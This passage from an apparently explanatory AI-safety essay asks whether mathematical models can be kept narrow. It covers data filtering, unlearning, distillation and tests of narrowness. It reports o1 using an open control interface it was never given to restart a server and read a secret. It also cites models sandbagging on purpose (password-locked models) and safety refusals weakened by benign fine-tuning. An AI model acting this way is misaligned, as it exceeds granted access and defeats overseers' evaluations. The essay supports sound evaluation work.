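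The models without code also remained general in other respects. The larger one scored 53.8% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, compared with 52.0% for the model trained on everything. All these models were weak at mathematics by current standards. The researchers did not apply RL to them, test them as agents or try to teach them programming afterwards.

It would be valuable to test RL on mathematics with a model pretrained without code. If RL mostly strengthens abilities learned in pretraining, it should improve the model's programming only a little. If programming improved substantially anyway, developers could not rely on selecting pretraining data to keep a mathematical model narrow.

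#### Filtering out a body of facts

Data selection has worked better against specific knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological weapons out of the pretraining data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the rest. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this far better than models safeguarded only after pretraining, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, for example in search results.

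Planning would be harder to filter out of a mathematical model's training data than knowledge of a pathogen. A filter can find documents about a pathogen by their particular names and terms, but planning appears in recipes, novels, travel advice and project notes. It also appears in every long proof, where the writer decides which lemma to prove first and how the parts will fit together, so removing text that teaches planning would also remove much of mathematics.

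### Removing abilities afterwards

Unlearning is further training intended to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model. Developers favour it because it costs far less than repeating pretraining, but the removal is often shallow. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) attacked several unlearned models in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. One popular method scrambles the model's internal representation of text about a dangerous subject. After a model was unlearned this way, fine-tuning it on ten unrelated examples restored most of the dangerous ability.

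Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a more revealing test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They had models unlearn a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and tested them on the others. If unlearning had erased the information, retraining on some facts would not restore unrelated ones. The retrained models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the other facts. The same test could be used on a mathematical model that seems to have lost its programming ability, by retraining it on Python exercises and then testing it on databases or shell commands.

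#### Distillation into a fresh model

A developer can instead suppress the unwanted ability and then train a new model to imitate the result, without reusing the old weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first trained a model to imitate one that had never learned the unwanted ability. A little further training brought the ability back, so imitation had suppressed it without removing it. They then trained a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the suppressed one. The new model learned the suppressed model's behaviour but not its hidden ability, because it was trained only on that model's outputs.

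Training a student from scratch takes a lot of computation. To reduce this, the researchers also tried adding random noise to a copy of the suppressed model's weights, then repairing the damaged copy by distillation. More noise made the removal more robust but required more repair. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted retraining as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation.

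These experiments tested removing skills as well as facts. In one, a small model had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, and in another it had to lose Korean but keep English. These skills are easier to remove than planning, because a developer can write separate examples of what to keep and what to remove. A teacher's solutions to hard mathematics problems would include its planning, so the student would learn to plan at least within proofs. Whether it could then plan a software project depends on how far that skill transfers beyond mathematics.

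The fresh start also matters because a teacher can pass on traits through seemingly unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that a student trained on number sequences from a teacher that preferred owls came to prefer owls too. The effect appeared only when teacher and student started from the same base model or closely matched ones. Distilling a general model's mathematics into a copy of its own base could therefore transmit more than mathematics, whereas a student with different initial weights should avoid this channel.

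### Whether persistence stays in mathematics

All the approaches so far treat abilities as separable. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a reason to doubt this. They argue that hard problems reward a system for continuing after setbacks, looking for other ways around and using whatever is available, so training on them strengthens a general tendency to pursue goals. On this view, a sufficiently strong mathematical model would have learned to overcome obstacles and would do so in other settings too.

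In one of OpenAI's safety tests, o1 had to break into a server and read a secret text, but a fault in the test had kept the server from starting. The model scanned the network, found a control interface that someone had left open by mistake, and used it to start the server with a command that printed the secret. Nobody had asked it to repair or restart anything. This was an unexpected form of persistence, but OpenAI did not disclose what o1 had trained on, so we can't conclude from this episode that the persistence came from mathematics.

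The controlled evidence on whether training in one area improves work in another is mixed. Mehta and colleagues found that a habit of finishing work can carry over between subjects, since training a model on long office tasks improved its software engineering. RL on mathematics also made a small model somewhat better at household tasks in ALFWorld, though much of that gain may come from learning to issue readable commands. But the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up their most ambitious aims early, even though they ran on a frontier model trained with extensive RL. Practice on hard, checkable problems evidently doesn't guarantee persistence on open-ended ones.

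The form of the training probably matters more than the subject. A contest problem has no server to restart or other environment to change, so RL on such problems gives a model no chance to learn the habit of changing its environment in order to succeed. OpenAI's agents did research mathematics with code, stored web pages and days of work, and training on that kind of work offers many such chances. The argument therefore applies weakly to a model that trains only on short-answer problems and much more strongly to one that trains on long mathematical projects with tools. It would be stronger still if the training were varied, provided van der Weij and colleagues are right that varied training favours strategies that work everywhere.

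AlphaGeometry suggests a way to get persistence without teaching it to a model. An ordinary program keeps trying new constructions up to a fixed limit, and the language model only proposes the next one. AlphaProof's search over proof steps similarly runs outside its network. A developer could build a persistent mathematical system this way without the network ever having to decide whether to continue. This works only where a program can check every step, and it would not stop a general agent from calling the whole system as a tool.

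Mathematics training can also change a model's behaviour without changing its abilities. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that chat models became more willing to follow harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data, including the grade-school problems of GSM8K. Much of the change depended on the prompt, and it shrank when the researchers fine-tuned without a safety instruction and added one at test time. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What Is in Your "Safe" Data?*, searched ordinary training sets for the harmless examples that most weakened a chat model's refusals. Many were lists or mathematics questions. After fine-tuning on 100 of the selected examples, the model complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with under 20% after 100 random ones. Both results come from SFT. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, RL on mathematics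 also lowered the score for refusing harmful requests, by almost 8 points for Qwen and about 1 point for Gemma, but the drop was much smaller than after SFT.

### Testing a claim of narrowness

A claim that a mathematical model is narrow should state which abilities the model lacks, what level it stays below, and how much effort someone has spent trying to raise it above that level. "The model scores poorly on programming" is too vague. A useful test should also compare the model with at least its base model and a control of the same size that never had those abilities.

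Out-of-domain tests should run at every saved checkpoint. A single score at the end can miss a temporary peak, and Hu and colleagues found that the gap between gains in mathematics and results elsewhere kept growing during a second pass over the same problems. The tests must also be large enough to detect small differences. If two models each attempt 200 tasks and succeed on about half, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is about 10 percentage points, which is larger than most reported transfer effects. With 2,000 tasks it is about 3 points. Testers should also show the model the expected answer format and inspect failures by hand.

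Each problem needs many attempts, because a single attempt would have missed Gemma's gain on BoxNet. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, a tester needs 299 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Multiple-choice tasks are useless for detecting rare successes because a model can solve them by guessing. Writing a working program or completing a command-line task is a better test.

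The tests should then give the model tools, such as a shell, a Python interpreter, a search engine and documentation, because it may be able to use knowledge that it lacks in its weights. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could do this when the prompt supplied the knowledge. A tester should also connect the model to an ordinary agent that keeps track of the task and sends the model the hard questions. If the agent does much better with this help than without it, the pair poses a risk that tests of the model alone would not reveal.

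In retraining, the most demanding part of the test, the tester fine-tunes the model on a few hundred examples of the missing ability, tries several learning rates, and tries RL on easy tasks from the same field. Training on correct demonstrations should also expose a model that was underperforming on purpose, as it did for the password-locked models. Some of the final test tasks should come from parts of the field that the retraining did not cover, as in Deeb and Roger.

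The control model gives these results a scale. Let $n_{\text{narrow}}$ be the number of examples that the supposedly narrow model needs to reach a chosen score, and $n_{\text{control}}$ the number that the control needs. Their ratio,

$$R = \frac{n_{\text{narrow}}}{n_{\text{control}}},$$

measures how much of the ability was still there. If the control needs 20,000 examples and the narrow model needs 400, $R$ is 0.02, and the original training had hidden the ability rather than removed it. A ratio near 1 would mean that the mathematical model offers no shortcut to the missing ability. For a model with strong mathematics, even an honest attempt might end up well below 1, because some of what makes a good mathematician may also make programming or planning quicker to learn.
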